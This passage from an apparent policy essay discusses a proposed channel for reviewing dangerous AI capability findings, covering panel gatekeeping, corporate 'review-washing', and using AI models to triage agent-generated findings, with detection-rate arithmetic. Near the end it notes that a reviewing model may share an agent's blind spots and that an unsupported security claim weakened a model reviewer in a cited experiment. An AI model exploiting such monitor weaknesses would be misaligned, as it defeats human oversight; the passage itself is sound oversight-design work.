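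A small panel could turn into a gatekeeper. Its members would know secrets, and they might favour people who shared their views. Fixed terms would help, and so would letting the finder seek a second opinion. The channel could also publish how many findings it had cleared, so that outsiders could see if it was becoming too cautious. Even so, the panel's advice could gradually turn into permission, because researchers would no longer be free to ignore it if funders or insurers began asking for it.

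Companies might also use the channel to make a risky project look responsible, by announcing that independent experts had reviewed it. The Partnership on AI suggested giving a certificate or stamp of approval to organisations that follow a panel's advice. That would be a mistake, because it would give companies something to advertise and advisers a reason to please them. A better rule would forbid a company from mentioning the advice in public unless it also released the written opinion, with only the hazardous details removed. The Partnership also warned that a company might keep its methods secret for profit and claim that it was being responsible.

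### When AI agents are the finders

AI agents could produce more findings than any human panel can read. The office in the 2024 proposal would have handled up to 1,000 reports a year, whereas Anthropic's models produced almost 38,000 possible software flaws between April and early November 2026. Dangerous training methods are surely much rarer than software flaws, but a company that lets agents run thousands of training experiments may create one without anybody noticing, so no worried engineer would ask for advice. Another AI model may be the only reviewer fast enough to look at everything.

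Experience with software flaws suggests that models are better at establishing facts than at judging importance. Outside security firms confirmed nearly all the Anthropic findings they checked, but Daniel Stenberg, who may be stricter than other maintainers, decided that most of the curl reports he assessed were not security flaws. The reviewer of a capability finding would mainly have to judge importance, and there is little public evidence on how well models do this for unpublished AI methods.

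Suppose agents produce 10,000 findings a year, of which ten are dangerous. A model that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send people about 509 findings to examine. An office of 15 could examine that many. But the model would miss one dangerous finding, and checking 200 of the cleared ones at random would have only a 2% chance of discovering it. The company could better measure how well the model works by hiding old cases that experts already consider dangerous among the new ones and counting how many the model catches.

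The reviewing model may share the blind spots of the agent that produced the finding, particularly if the same company trained both. A model from another company would be more independent, but it would have to run on isolated hardware so that its maker couldn't learn the method. The channel also shouldn't rely on the model's own discretion, because an unsupported claim of security easily weakened it in Bottazzi and Park's experiment.

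For these reasons, a model should sort the findings that nobody has worried about, and people should handle the rest. The engineer is already worried, so her question should go to a person even if the model rates her method as harmless.
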